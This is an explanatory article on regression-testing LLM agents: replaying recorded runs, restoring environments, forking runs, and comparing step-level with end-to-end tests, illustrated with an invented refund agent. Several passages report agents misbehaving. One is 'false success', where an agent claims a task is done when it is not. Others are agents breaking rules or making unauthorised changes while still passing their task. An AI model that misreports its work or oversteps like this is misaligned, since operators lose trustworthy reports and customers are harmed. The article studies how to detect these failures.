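Developers usually start with a *container*, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine. This restores the software as it was on the day of the incident, and developers can cut off the container's network access so that no trial pays out real money. But a container normally uses the clock of the machine it runs on, so it would not have prevented the mistake with the 30-day limit. It also lacks the load of real traffic, which may have caused the lookup to fail.

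A database snapshot restores the records to their state at one moment, and reloading it before each trial undoes the last trial's changes. If the invented shop's only snapshot is from after the bad refund, somebody has to undo the refund in the copy. Snapshots of real customers' data also raise privacy problems, and removing personal details can remove the bug. If a script renumbered the orders to protect customers, order 4815 might become order 12, and a refund of $12 would be much harder to recognise as the same mistake.

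For agents that browse the web, developers can save the pages from the original run and serve the saved copies. This works as long as the agent follows roughly the same path. A saved shop page can't return results for a new search or process a form, and links that the agent didn't follow the first time won't work. Running a private copy of the whole website solves this, if its software is available. Both kinds of copy become outdated as the live site changes, so an agent can keep passing the test while failing on the current site.

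Developers can also replace a service with a small program that imitates it. Such a program is cheap, safe and easy to control, but it only produces errors that somebody thought of. The lookup in the invented test always fails, whereas the real one fails in some runs and might well work on a second try. An agent that sensibly retries therefore gains nothing in the test. Developers can cover this case with a second version in which the first lookup fails and the next one succeeds. The tool description that the model reads should also match the real one, because it affects what the agent does. Huo and colleagues want stand-ins for tools to reproduce the effects of these descriptions on the agent's reasoning.

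The hardest part to imitate is the customer. A recorded message is enough if the agent never asks a question, but a repaired agent might ask for the customer's email address, and a recording can't reply. Many tests therefore use a second language model to play the customer. It can answer any question, but it adds its own randomness and may be more patient and articulate than someone angry about a late delivery. It can also make mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, which then look like the agent's mistakes. Giving the simulated customer a fixed list of facts helps, as does checking its side of the conversation before counting a trial as a failure.

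Given these losses, it makes sense to run the controlled test on every change and occasionally rerun it live against a safe copy of the current systems. If their results start to differ, the simulation is probably out of date.

### Replaying 71 failures in AppWorld

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied how closely a rebuilt environment can match the original. They used AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps, including a phone, an email service and a music player. They took all 71 failed runs from a set of 147 old runs of an agent based on GPT-4o.

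Each replay started a fresh copy of AppWorld in a container without network access and executed the code that the agent had written in the original run. The replays used no language model, so any mismatch had to come from the environment or from how the replay ran.

Liu and Lu replayed every failure twice under the declared settings, which set the random-number generator to a fixed seed once at the start, and twice more with the generator reset to that seed before each interaction, for a total of 284 attempts. Under their strictest rule, a case matched if both attempts reproduced the printed output, the database changes, and the grader's verdict with its counts of passed and failed checks. They then recounted the matches under looser rules.

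| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the generator made 26 more cases reproducible under the strict rule, 4 when the printed text was ignored, and none when only the verdict counted. The lower rows are missing one case because a long run did not finish within the ten-minute limit.

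Most of the gap came from login tokens. Under the declared settings, 25 replays stopped matching at printed text that involved a token's expiry. When Liu and Lu let the remaining code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the correct database changes and the correct verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. A developer who required identical text would have discarded these failures as impossible to reproduce.

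Ignoring the text is safe here only because the code was fixed. A live agent reads the text and might react to it.

The other four mismatches were real differences in the data. The printed output and verdict were right, but the phone app's database contained different rows, including users, text messages and password reset codes. The grader didn't detect these differences because it checks only what the task requires.

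### When matching states come apart

The more worrying result concerns a run that passed every check. Both kinds of replay reproduced the output, database changes and verdict of this run, which had 65 interactions and 20 logins. Even the rows in the two final databases were the same. Liu and Lu then executed extra code in each.

Liu and Lu first requested a password reset for the same email address in both copies. The copies gave the same reply but stored different reset codes, because their random-number generators were at different points. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same seed just before the request, the codes matched. This difference is fairly harmless, since either code would work.

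In the second experiment, resetting the random number generator before every interaction produced the same token at all 20 logins, while the declared settings produced 20 different ones. The tokens were identical because AppWorld chooses each token's expiry time at random and its simulated clock stands still during a task. The new code logged out with the latest token, then tried to use the first token to read data and change a playlist. Both requests worked when the tokens differed, because the first was still valid, but AppWorld refused them when the tokens were identical, because logging out had cancelled the only token. AppWorld kept the list of cancelled tokens in memory, not in the database, so comparing databases could not have revealed the problem.

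To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu forced both copies to log out with the first token, and both refused the requests. When they forced both to log out with a different token, both accepted the requests. A technical fault spoiled one of the two pairs of attempts in this second check.

A file system can also have hidden state. In a constructed example from another benchmark, a copy of the file system left out the private record of which folder was open. The copy looked identical to the original, but the same command created a file in the top folder instead of the subfolder.

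In AppWorld, exporting a database after grading can also save the wrong one, because the grader changes which database the software treats as current. This would have made 10 of the 68 matching cases look like mismatches. Liu and Lu corrected all ten by exporting from the original databases. Taking the snapshot before the grader runs is simpler.

These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent, and many of the 71 failures belong to related tasks. The token problem appeared in a single run, with code that Liu and Lu wrote to expose it, so it shows that hidden state can matter but not how often. They also replayed 12 runs from the other benchmark and found no mismatches, but most of the calls in those runs were simple file operations.

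A frozen date and a fresh copy of the payments database are probably enough for the invented refund test, which starts from a clean order and ends when the grader reads that database. The developers would need to be more careful if they restored the agent halfway through a run and let it continue. If a login token had expired in the meantime, the refund tool could refuse the payment, and the unrepaired agent would appear to have stopped overpaying.

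## Recording an agent run and replaying it

A rebuilt test environment takes work to set up, and it can still differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. For some tests, developers can avoid most of these problems by recording everything the agent's code received from outside during the failed run, then running the code again with the same inputs.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

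Programmers already debug this way with rr, a free Linux tool. Mozilla built it to catch rare Firefox test failures, according to *To Catch a Failure* by O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains how rr works. A processor is mostly deterministic, so a program that starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs will do the same thing again. Those inputs come from the operating system. To read a file, for example, a program makes a *system call*, a request to the operating system. While recording, rr lets the call go ahead and saves the data that comes back. During replay, rr stops the program at the same call, skips it, and copies the saved data into the program's memory. The program then continues as if it had read the file, even if the file no longer exists.

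Replay also has to match the timing of the original run. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, can change the same piece of memory in a different order on each run. So rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them. During replay, it finds those moments again mainly by counting the conditional branches (roughly, "if" decisions) that the processor has executed. Recording made four of five test workloads take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, and the fifth, a build job that started thousands of short processes, took almost eight times as long. Despite the slowdown, *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a method for checking concurrent systems, records test runs with rr so that developers can step through a failure exactly as it happened.

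O'Callahan and colleagues warn that a small error in a replay may have no visible effect until long afterwards, when its cause is hard to find. They therefore added many checks to rr that report a mismatch as early as possible. Similar checks would also help anyone replaying an agent.

In principle, rr could record an agent's code, since the answers from models and tools arrive as ordinary network data. But rr needs the program to execute exactly the same instructions as before, so it can't show what a repaired version would have done. *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes DORA, a system that can replay a recording with a modified program. In the paper's simplest example, a program prints the current time, and a modified version writes the time to a file instead. The recording contains no call to open that file,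 but DORA can treat the call as an addition and still return the recorded time when the program requests the time. Whenever the program departs from the recording, DORA tries several explanations and looks for the replay that differs least from the original run.

Viennot and colleagues used DORA to replay real attacks on patched programs and confirm that the patches worked. DORA can't handle major changes to how a program divides up its processes or shared memory, but most bug fixes are much smaller.

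### Choosing what to record

Recording an agent run at the agent's *boundaries* makes more sense than recording it at the level of system calls. Boundaries are the points where the run depends on something outside the deterministic code, such as a model call or a tool call. A system-call log would be huge, and a one-line repair could change hundreds of its entries.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *R2*, give three rules for choosing such points in ordinary programs, and they carry over well to agents.

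- **Every route to the outside must pass through a recorded function.** If the invented shop's code can reach the payments database through two functions and the developers record only one, a replay will mix old answers with new ones.
- **Recorded functions must not share variables with the rest of the code.** Suppose the price lookup also adds to a count of failed lookups, which the scaffold reads later. The lookup doesn't run during replay, so the count stays at zero.
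- **Anything unpredictable must be behind a recorded function.** If the scaffold reads the clock to decide whether an order is less than 30 days old, the developers have to record the clock as well.

Recording at a higher level also saves space. When Guo and colleagues recorded a program's calls to its database library instead of the Windows functions underneath, the log shrank by up to 99%.

Once the developers have chosen the boundaries, the procedure for an agent is short:

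1. Mark each boundary in the code.
2. During the original run, save a record every time the code reaches a boundary. It contains the boundary's name, how many times the code has reached it so far, the input and the output. For a model call, it also contains the model version and settings.
3. To replay the run, start the code again with the same customer message.
4. When the code reaches a boundary, find the matching record.
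5. Return the recorded output without making the call.
6. Stop if no record matches, or if any records are left over at the end.

Chronicle, the replay tool that Chawla and Koul built, works in much this way. For the invented $4,815 refund, the recording would look like this:

| Boundary | Input | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 1st call | The customer's message | Look up the price of order 4815 |
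| Price lookup, 1st call | Order 4815 | Error |
| Model, 2nd call | The conversation so far, with the error | Refund $4,815 on order 4815 |
| Refund, 1st call | Order 4815, $4,815 | Paid |
| Model, 3rd call | The conversation so far, with the payment | "Your refund is on its way" |

Recording uses very few resources compared with running a model. Chronicle adds a median of 23 millionths of a second per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. Chawla and Koul timed 50 calls to a small model on a laptop with recording and 50 without it. The calls took about three seconds each, and the difference between the two sets was too small to distinguish from chance.

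The recording copies prompts and tool inputs, so Chronicle removes any passwords or personal details before saving it. Chronicle can't yet repeat an *exception*, the kind of error that interrupts a program, when it replays a failed call from the record. The invented shop's recording would therefore work if the price lookup returned its error as ordinary text, but not if it raised an exception. Chronicle also doesn't capture tools that run in parallel. If the developers forget to mark a boundary, that call runs live during the replay, with no warning.

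### Matching calls to records

Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so the second model call in the replay receives the second recorded model output. If the recording has three model calls and the new code makes two or four, the replay stops.

This rule misses some changes. Suppose a programmer accidentally moves the invented agent's check of the customer's identity from before the payment to after it. Each function still runs once, so both calls match their records and the replay continues. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this gap and suggest also saving a checksum of the call order, which the version they tested doesn't do. Matching by name and count can also return the wrong record. If a bug made the code look up order 4816, it would still receive the record for order 4815.

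Matching by the content of the request prevents this. The system SymTrace, which Liu and Lu compare with Chronicle, matches each request in a standardised form. Requests often contain details that change every time, such as today's date or a new login token, and without standardising, the replay would stop at the first call that included one. But if the developers strip out too much, two different requests can look the same.

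A replay should usually stop when it doesn't match the recording. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that by default ends a replay with an error if a model call has no recorded answer, a tool call doesn't match, or a recorded answer goes unused. A "permissive" setting lets the replay continue with a warning, but some model calls may then go to the real provider. A test could then pass because of a new model answer, so this setting is a poor choice for a regression suite.

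Developers also need to know which calls their software replays. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier evaluation of the same software, covers a version that replayed only the model's answers. Tool calls could still run live, depending on the level of potential harm given in their labels. With that version, a refund tool wrongly labelled as read-only might have paid the invented customer a second time. The newer version can replay many tool results, but it reports unexpected network connections without blocking them, so replays also need a container with no network access.

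A mismatch means that the recording no longer fits the code, not that the agent failed. The result is therefore "unresolved", and the developers should make a new recording.

### Full replay, cut-point replay and forks

In *full replay*, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the ordinary code between the boundaries runs. This includes code that reads the model's text, chooses which tool to call, or shortens the conversation history. Full replay can therefore test changes to that code.

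If the model had correctly asked to refund $62 and the scaffold had picked up the order number by mistake, full replay would give a repaired scaffold the same model text, and the developers could check whether it now requests $62. In the example, though, the model itself wrote $4,815. If the developers add a limit inside the refund tool, full replay can't test it, because the replay returns "Paid" without running the tool.

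*Cut-point replay* solves this by running chosen boundaries live with new code while the others return their recorded outputs. The invented shop's developers would replay the first two model calls and the failed lookup from the recording, and run the refund tool live on a copy of the payments database. The tool would then receive a request for $4,815 every time, and would always pay it unless the limit was in place. One run is therefore enough to test the limit, whereas the live agent would make the mistake in only half of its trials.

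The developers still have to decide whether to replay the third model call or run it live. If they replay it, the agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way even though the tool has just refused to pay it. That doesn't matter if they only want to test the limit. To also test whether the agent recovers sensibly, they must run the call live more than once, because the model might hand the case to a person in one run and try another wrong amount in another.

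A *fork* is a new live run that starts from a reconstructed point in the recorded one. The developers could restore the conversation and the shop's systems to the moment after the failed lookup, then let the agent continue 40 times. With the old agent, about 20 of the 40 continuations should end in the wrong refund. Forks can test changes to what the model decides, which neither full replay nor a test of the refund tool can do. They also avoid repeating the beginning of the run, which could save a lot when an agent works for hours before it fails.

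### Restoring the middle of a run

A fork's reliability depends on how accurately its starting state was restored. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) defines a restoration as successful if any fixed series of actions, up to a chosen length, has the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities from the restored state as from the original. This is stricter than requiring the two states to look alike.

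One way to restore the state is to repeat every recorded action from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this in a deterministic environment and checks that each result matches the recording byte for byte before it changes anything. It then runs new live continuations from both the agent's original action and a replacement action at the same step, and compares them. The comparison is necessary because the agent sometimes recovers even without the replacement.

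When a run is long, loading a saved copy can be faster than replaying it. *RippleCP* (2026) takes an average of about 4 seconds to save a coding agent's files and conversation, and about 10 seconds to restore them. But the copies don't include running processes or open tool sessions, so a web server the agent had started to test its work would be missing after the restore.

Comparing restored copies of a saved state only with one another can miss differences from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from the middle of runs in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools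 failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, which is the failure rate of the invented shop's price lookup.

The saved states didn't include the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed, so every copy got the same wrong series of failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all the copies matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the grades wouldn't have revealed it either, because the final grade was the same in every case. A restored copy should therefore be compared with the run it came from.

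### Six incidents in Chronicle

Chawla and Koul tested cut-point replay on six small agents that each call a model, then a tool, then the model again. The failures include a refund based on an order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email sent to too many people, and a deleted production file. In another, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The fix in each case is a check inside the tool, such as a limit on trade size.

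Each test takes the first model call from the recording and runs the rest live. All six faulty tools failed these tests, while the repaired and harmlessly edited versions passed. Chawla and Koul compared these tests with ones that return a recorded output at every boundary. All three versions failed those tests in all six cases, because the recorded result is unsafe and changing the tool can't alter it.

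They also tried 192 *mutants*, copies of the repaired tools with one small deliberate error each. The cut-point tests caught 51 of them, and the tests that replayed every boundary caught none.

Only 51 of the 192 mutants were caught, but 110 of the 141 missed mutants were impossible to catch with these recordings. For example, the invented shop's limit blocks any refund greater than the price paid. A mutant might block refunds greater than *or equal to* the price, which would stop every correct full refund. Both versions block $4,815 on a $62 order, so replaying the recorded mistake gives the same result. To catch the mutant, the developers need the opposite case from their test specification, where the lookup works and the agent must refund $62. Other mutants are impossible to catch because they change code that the recorded request never reaches.

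The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that changed what the tool did with the recorded input. The 31 they missed changed details that the tests are designed to ignore, such as a status label, and none of them let the recorded unsafe action through.

These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about how well it would work on real agents. Chawla and Koul simulated the model calls with simple code that always gives the same answer, so getting identical results from 20 full replays in a row only confirms that the replay software works. They also wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and none of the six agents has the loops and retries that make real failures hard to reproduce.

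### How quickly a changed agent leaves the recording

Cut-point replay works well for the refund limit because the limit has no effect until the agent tries to pay. A new model, however, could start acting differently at the first step. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon such differences appear.

The question arose from evaluating *routers*, programs that save money by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Some switch models during an agent's run. Researchers often evaluate routers with recorded outputs from each model, which assumes that the rest of the run would have stayed the same after a switch.

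Gonuguntla tested this assumption with about 900 runs of a simple coding agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used a Qwen model with either 4 billion or 14 billion parameters, at temperature 0. After each original run, Gonuguntla created forks at 30% and 70% of its length. Each fork started in a fresh container, repeated the agent's earlier commands, and gave the model the same conversation history. One fork then continued with the other model, and a control fork continued with the original model.

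The restored environments seem to have been accurate. Of 11,702 repeated commands, only one returned a different exit code, the number that indicates whether a command succeeded. This check didn't compare the commands' printed output, so it could have missed smaller differences.

The main measure was how much of the original run remained valid after the fork. Suppose the original run had 20 more commands, and the fork repeated the first one exactly but not the second. Only 5% of the remaining run would then be valid, because everything after the second command happened in a situation that the fork never reached. The averages were:

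| Original model | Point of the fork | Still valid with the other model | Still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

Switching models early in a run made the recording almost useless for predicting what came next. About three quarters of these forks differed from it at their first command. Later switches led to less divergence, perhaps because the new model started with files that the old one had already edited. There were also fewer commands left that could differ.

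The measure counts two commands as different even if they do the same thing, so listing a folder's files with the options in another order would end the valid part of the run. The comparison with the control forks partly corrects for this, and in every row the other model diverged from the recording sooner than the original model did.

With the small model, 90 to 96% of control forks eventually differed from the original run, even though nothing had been changed and the temperature was 0. With the large model, 50 to 53% did. Both models were *quantized*, meaning their numbers were stored less precisely to save memory, but the small one used FP8 and the large one used AWQ. Since the models differed in both size and quantization method, it's unclear from this experiment which explains the difference in rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeated its actions exactly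 when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. This fits the earlier finding that results can depend on how a server groups requests.

Gonuguntla also checked whether recordings could predict if a switched run would solve its task. The prediction was the new model's result when it did the whole task alone. It was right at least 96% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. Three of the switched runs succeeded, two of them on the same task, and all three had been predicted to fail. Two other runs were predicted to succeed but failed, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate.

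Five cases are too few to say how often such predictions go wrong. The experiment was limited to one scaffold, 50 steps and a short conversation history, and the two models solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks on their own. Stronger models might agree more often on the obvious next command, or they might find more ways to do the same task. The result about commands is more convincing than the result about success, because an agent's path can change even if it doesn't solve the task.

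### Which changes need live runs

A recording stays valid up to the first boundary where the change could affect either the input or the output. For the invented shop, this gives a fairly clear rule for each possible repair:

| Change | First affected point | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold reads refund amounts correctly | Code after the second model call | Full replay |
| The refund tool has a limit | The refund | Cut-point replay with the refund tool live |
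| The scaffold sends failed lookups straight to a person | Code after the lookup | Cut-point replay with the handover tool live |
| The lookup returns a clearer error | The second model call | Many forks from just after the lookup |
| The agent has a new system prompt, tool description or model | The first model call | Many live runs from the customer's message |

With a routing change like the one in the third row, a strict replay would stop because the repaired scaffold no longer makes the second model call, which leaves that call's record unmatched. The developers have to set the replay to use the recording only as far as the failed lookup.

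A fork is a good way to test the clearer error message because nothing before the lookup could have depended on it. A new system prompt, however, could also change the steps before the lookup. The old agent wrote the first request for the price under the old prompt, and the new agent might ask for the customer's email address first or hand the case over immediately. Forks from after the lookup would only test the new agent in a situation it may rarely reach. They can give a quick first impression of a new prompt, but full live runs have to confirm it.

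As a compromise, some replay software runs the new model live but returns recorded results for its tool calls. ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production* shows how to do this for a refund agent, replacing GPT-5.4 with the cheaper GPT-5 nano on 50 recorded conversations. In its example, a tool call that matches none of the recordings stops the replay, so the new model can't make a real payment. Recorded results work best for tools that only read information. If the new model cancels an order and then checks it, a recording from before the cancellation may show the order as still active.

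Developers should also count the replays that stop. Suppose the invented shop replays 40 recorded conversations with a new model, and 15 stop at an unmatched call while the other 25 pass. Reporting a 100% pass rate would be a mistake, because the 25 that finished are the ones where the new model behaved most like the old one. Any new kind of mistake is more likely to be among the 15 that stopped, so the developers should run those live in the test environment before deciding anything about the model.

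## Testing the whole task or a single step

A regression test can cover an agent's whole task or only the decision that went wrong. An *end-to-end test* starts from the initial state, lets the agent work until it stops, and grades the result. A *step-level test* gives the model the recorded history up to one decision, samples the next action many times, and grades only those actions.

### The refund tested both ways

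For the invented shop, the recorded history contains the system prompt, the tool definitions, the customer's message, the agent's request for the price, and the lookup error. The developers send this history to the model 40 times. With the old version, they can expect about 20 replies to ask for a refund of $4,815 and the rest to retry the lookup or hand the case to a person.

The test doesn't carry out these actions, so it doesn't need the payments database, simulated customer or working login tokens that a fork from the same point would need.

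In the whole task, the wrong refund happens in only 10% of runs (0.2 × 0.5), because the lookup usually works. In the step-level test the lookup has already failed, so the developers see the mistake in 50% of samples. Each sample also takes one model call, whereas the recorded run took three. Here is roughly what it costs to watch the invented agent make this decision 40 times:

| Test | Runs | Model calls |
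|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, lookup fails one time in five | 200 | 600 |
| End-to-end, lookup always fails | 40 | 120 |
| Step-level | 40 | 40 |

Most of the saving here comes from forcing the lookup to fail, but that only works if the developers know how to recreate the situation. When an agent fails after a long and unusual conversation, using the recorded history may be the only practical way to recreate it.

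Step-level tests are even more useful for rare situations. If the lookup failed in only one run in a hundred, 60 ordinary end-to-end trials would have a 55% chance of containing no failed lookup, and would then miss any mistake the agent makes after one.

### Reaching the decision and making it

The 10% failure rate can fall for two different reasons. If the invented shop makes its lookup more reliable, so that it fails in one run in 50, the wrong refund rate drops to 1%, but the agent still makes the mistake half the time when the lookup fails. A better prompt that cuts the mistake from 50% to 5% of failed lookups would also lower the rate to 1%. The end-to-end scores are identical, but the shop that only repaired the lookup will be back at 10% if the lookup becomes as unreliable as before.

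Developers can get both numbers from an end-to-end test if they record whether each trial reached the important situation. The lookup failed in 12 of the original 60 trials, and 6 of those 12 ended in the wrong refund.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides failures this way in simulated computer-security tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information and use it several steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. It found the information in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of those, so forgetting could explain at most one of the 10 failures.

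In a larger experiment, 95.4% of runs found the information when given a hint about how to reach the different services, compared with 65.5% when given an irrelevant message of the same length. The same hint lowered that share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. Developers should therefore measure both numbers again when they change the model.

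### What a single step leaves out

Suppose the invented shop adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to retry a failed lookup once. The agent now retries in all 40 samples of the step-level test, so it passes all of them. But the test stops before showing what the agent does after a second error.

If the agent still makes up an amount half the time after a second failed lookup, and lookups fail independently, the failure rate for the whole task is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%. If the lookup service tends to be down for several minutes, so the second attempt always fails too, the rate is still 10%, and the repair has only moved the mistake one step later. An end-to-end test with a lookup that always fails would catch this, as would another step-level test with two errors in its history.

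A step-level test can also fail an agent that works well. The model might try to refund $4,815, then sensibly hand the case to a person when the tool rejects the request. Or a new version might get the price from the customer's receipt and never call the lookup, so its behaviour after a failed lookup would hardly matter.

The recorded history also contains the old version's words. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) notes that such histories may omit the intermediate reasoning a model would normally see, and proposes a compromise called *semi-online evaluation*. If the new model's action exactly matches the recorded one, the test adds the new model's own reasoning to the history for later steps; otherwise, it falls back on the recording. This gives the model a more natural history, but the test still can't show where a different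 action would have led.

Finally, the grader may reject a good action that nobody thought of. For the refund decision, it's safer to list what the agent must not do than to require a handover. The step-level grader can fail any refund other than $62 and accept everything else. An agent could then pass by doing nothing, so the end-to-end test still has to check that the customer gets help.

### How well step scores predict finished tasks

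Most research on this question concerns benchmarks that average over thousands of decisions. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phones and websites through the screen. Benchmarks for these agents often record only one correct action per step. An agent that chooses that action is probably right, but one that chooses another may be wrong or may have found an equally good alternative.

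They prove a lower limit on the agent's success rate in whole tasks:

success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average chance that the agent chooses the recorded action, and V is the average chance that it chooses a different valid one. C measures how far the agent's own runs stray from the recordings. If C is 3, the agent can meet a situation up to three times as often as it appears in the recordings. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never enters a situation missing from the recordings.

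If an agent on a ten-step task chooses the recorded action 70% of the time and another valid action 28% of the time, it is guaranteed to succeed in at least 80% of runs when C is 1, and at least 40% when C is 3. A developer who knows only the 70% match rate has to assume that V is zero. The lower limit then falls below zero, so the step score can't establish that the agent does well, even if it does.

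In practice, step scores give some indication of whole-task success. Yang and colleagues compared the two across many intermediate versions of their models and found a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.89 when the training method discouraged the model from moving far from its starting behaviour, and 0.63 when it didn't. This fits the theory, because a model that changes less should also stray less from familiar situations.

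*OpenCUA* (2025) also reports a clear positive correlation between step scores and success on whole tasks for agents that operate computers, using a benchmark that can accept more than one action at a step. The whole tasks were limited to 15 steps, which left little room to recover from mistakes. When agents have more room to recover, step scores can underestimate their performance. *UItron* (2025) found that the same model consistently did better when it could act freely than when it had to follow recordings, where a single failed step fails the whole task.

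The evidence from customer support is less encouraging. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on synthetic support conversations, then tested them on 542 single decisions from 84 other conversations, always with the correct history. After training, average success rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. But when the models had to continue from their own earlier replies, the best one completed only 8 of the 77 conversations that needed tools, and two completed none. A language model also judged whether the customer's goal had been met without broken rules or tool errors, and it passed none of the conversations.

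Much of this gap would exist even if a model's mistakes never affected its later decisions. The conversations had a median of six decisions, and a model that gets each one right 47.7% of the time would get all six right only about 1% of the time. The whole-conversation test was also strict, since it required exact tool calls and used scripted customer replies. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the gap came from early mistakes that led to later ones.

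The more useful finding for regression testing is that the average hid a decline in tool calls. Gemma 3 4B's success rate over all decisions rose from 20.1% to 41.1%, while the share of its tool calls that exactly matched the reference fell from 3% to zero. Most of the decisions were written replies, and improvements there outweighed the decline. The invented shop should report the refund decision separately, because it would barely affect an average over hundreds of polite replies.

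### Correct results from unsafe runs

An end-to-end test that grades only the final state can miss mistakes that the agent later corrects. Suppose the agent in the invented example refunds $4,815, notices the mistake, reverses the payment and refunds $62. The final balance is right, so the test passes, even though the shop briefly paid out a large sum that it might not have got back.

The guide *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* gives another example, in which an agent looks up an order and issues the refund without verifying the customer's identity. The guide describes three ways to check the tools an agent used:

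- **Exact match** requires the same calls in the same order.
- **In-order match** requires certain calls in a certain order but allows others in between.
- **Any-order match** only requires that the calls occur.

In-order matching suits the identity check because the check is useless after the payment. It doesn't conflict with Anthropic's warning against fixed sequences as long as developers use it only for rules where the order matters.

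A safety rule should be scored as a separate pass or fail, so that good work elsewhere can't compensate for breaking it. In the guide's sample code, a run that looks up the order, reads the refund policy and pays the refund gets two thirds of the points, although it skipped the identity check. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

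Unsafe successes can be common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. They used GPT-5 to check whether the agent had followed the rules, reported facts correctly, done what it said it had done, and respected the customer's wishes. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one violation.

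In the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 originally beat Kimi K2 Thinking 68% to 61%. When only runs without violations counted, Kimi led 27% to 16%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. But they count every violation equally, so misquoting a policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised change to a booking does. The share of successes that would worry a business is probably smaller than the share flagged.

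*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's path without requiring a particular route. Its software checks whether each call in a run was possible at that moment, for example whether the tool existed and the record the call referred to was already there. In one test, a Llama 4 agent following an unchecked plan completed 148 of 200 tasks, but 138 of those successes came after an invalid call. Two GPT-5.4 agents both completed 94% of the same tasks, though one made an invalid call in 53% of runs and the other in 6%.

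Many invalid calls are harmless, such as trying to delete a contact before looking up its identifier. This check would also pass some disastrous valid calls, such as the invented $4,815 refund, which the refund tool accepted. Developers still need to write down forbidden actions themselves.

Grading the final state is still essential despite these gaps, because an agent may claim to have finished a task when the database shows that it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this *false success*.

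### Testing the tools and the scaffold separately

Developers can test some parts of an agent without running the model. The invented shop can call its refund tool directly with a request for $4,815 on a $62 order and check that the tool rejects the request. It can also check that a failed lookup returns a clear error. These *component tests* are fast and give the same result every time.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services combine such tests with tests of the agent's internal behaviour. They test individual components first, then how the components work together, and finally the whole agent. If the tests at one stage fail, the slower and more expensive tests in later stages don't run.

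To test how the parts work together, developers often replace the model with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns answers written in advance. In one test of an assistant for drivers, the mock greets the driver, calls the tools that check the car, and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up available appointments and booked one with the right identifier and reason. Because the test checks tool calls and not wording, they can translate the driver's request and reuse the same checks in other languages.

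Another of their agents investigates faults in cloud systems. Its test requires the agent to read the system's architecture before its logs, because different services produce similar error messages and an agent that starts with the logs may blame the wrong service.

Mocks can also hide the problem. If the invented shop's mock model always returns a request for a $62 refund, the test shows that the scaffold passes the amount on correctly, but not that the real model would produce it. Replacing the tools as well leaves even less to test. When Chawla and Koul used a recorded answer at every boundary, their tests caught none of their deliberately broken repairs.

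The tests of the driver assistant ran 96% of its code, counting statements and branches. That figure is a poor measure of how well they covered the situations in which the model had to make a decision. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of whether an agent's tests are thorough enough, and suggest measuring which tool sequences and environment changes the tests have exercised.

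Kohl and colleagues report that their approach made faults quicker to find and tests easier to reuse, but they didn't compare it with development without such tests. The main arguments for component tests are that they need few resources and that developers have long experience with them in ordinary software.

### Using the tests together

The invented shop could divide its tests like this:

| When | What to run |
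|---|---|
| Every change | Component tests of the lookup and refund tools, then step-level tests after one failed lookup and after two |
| Before each release | End-to-end tests with a lookup that works, one that fails once, and one that always fails |
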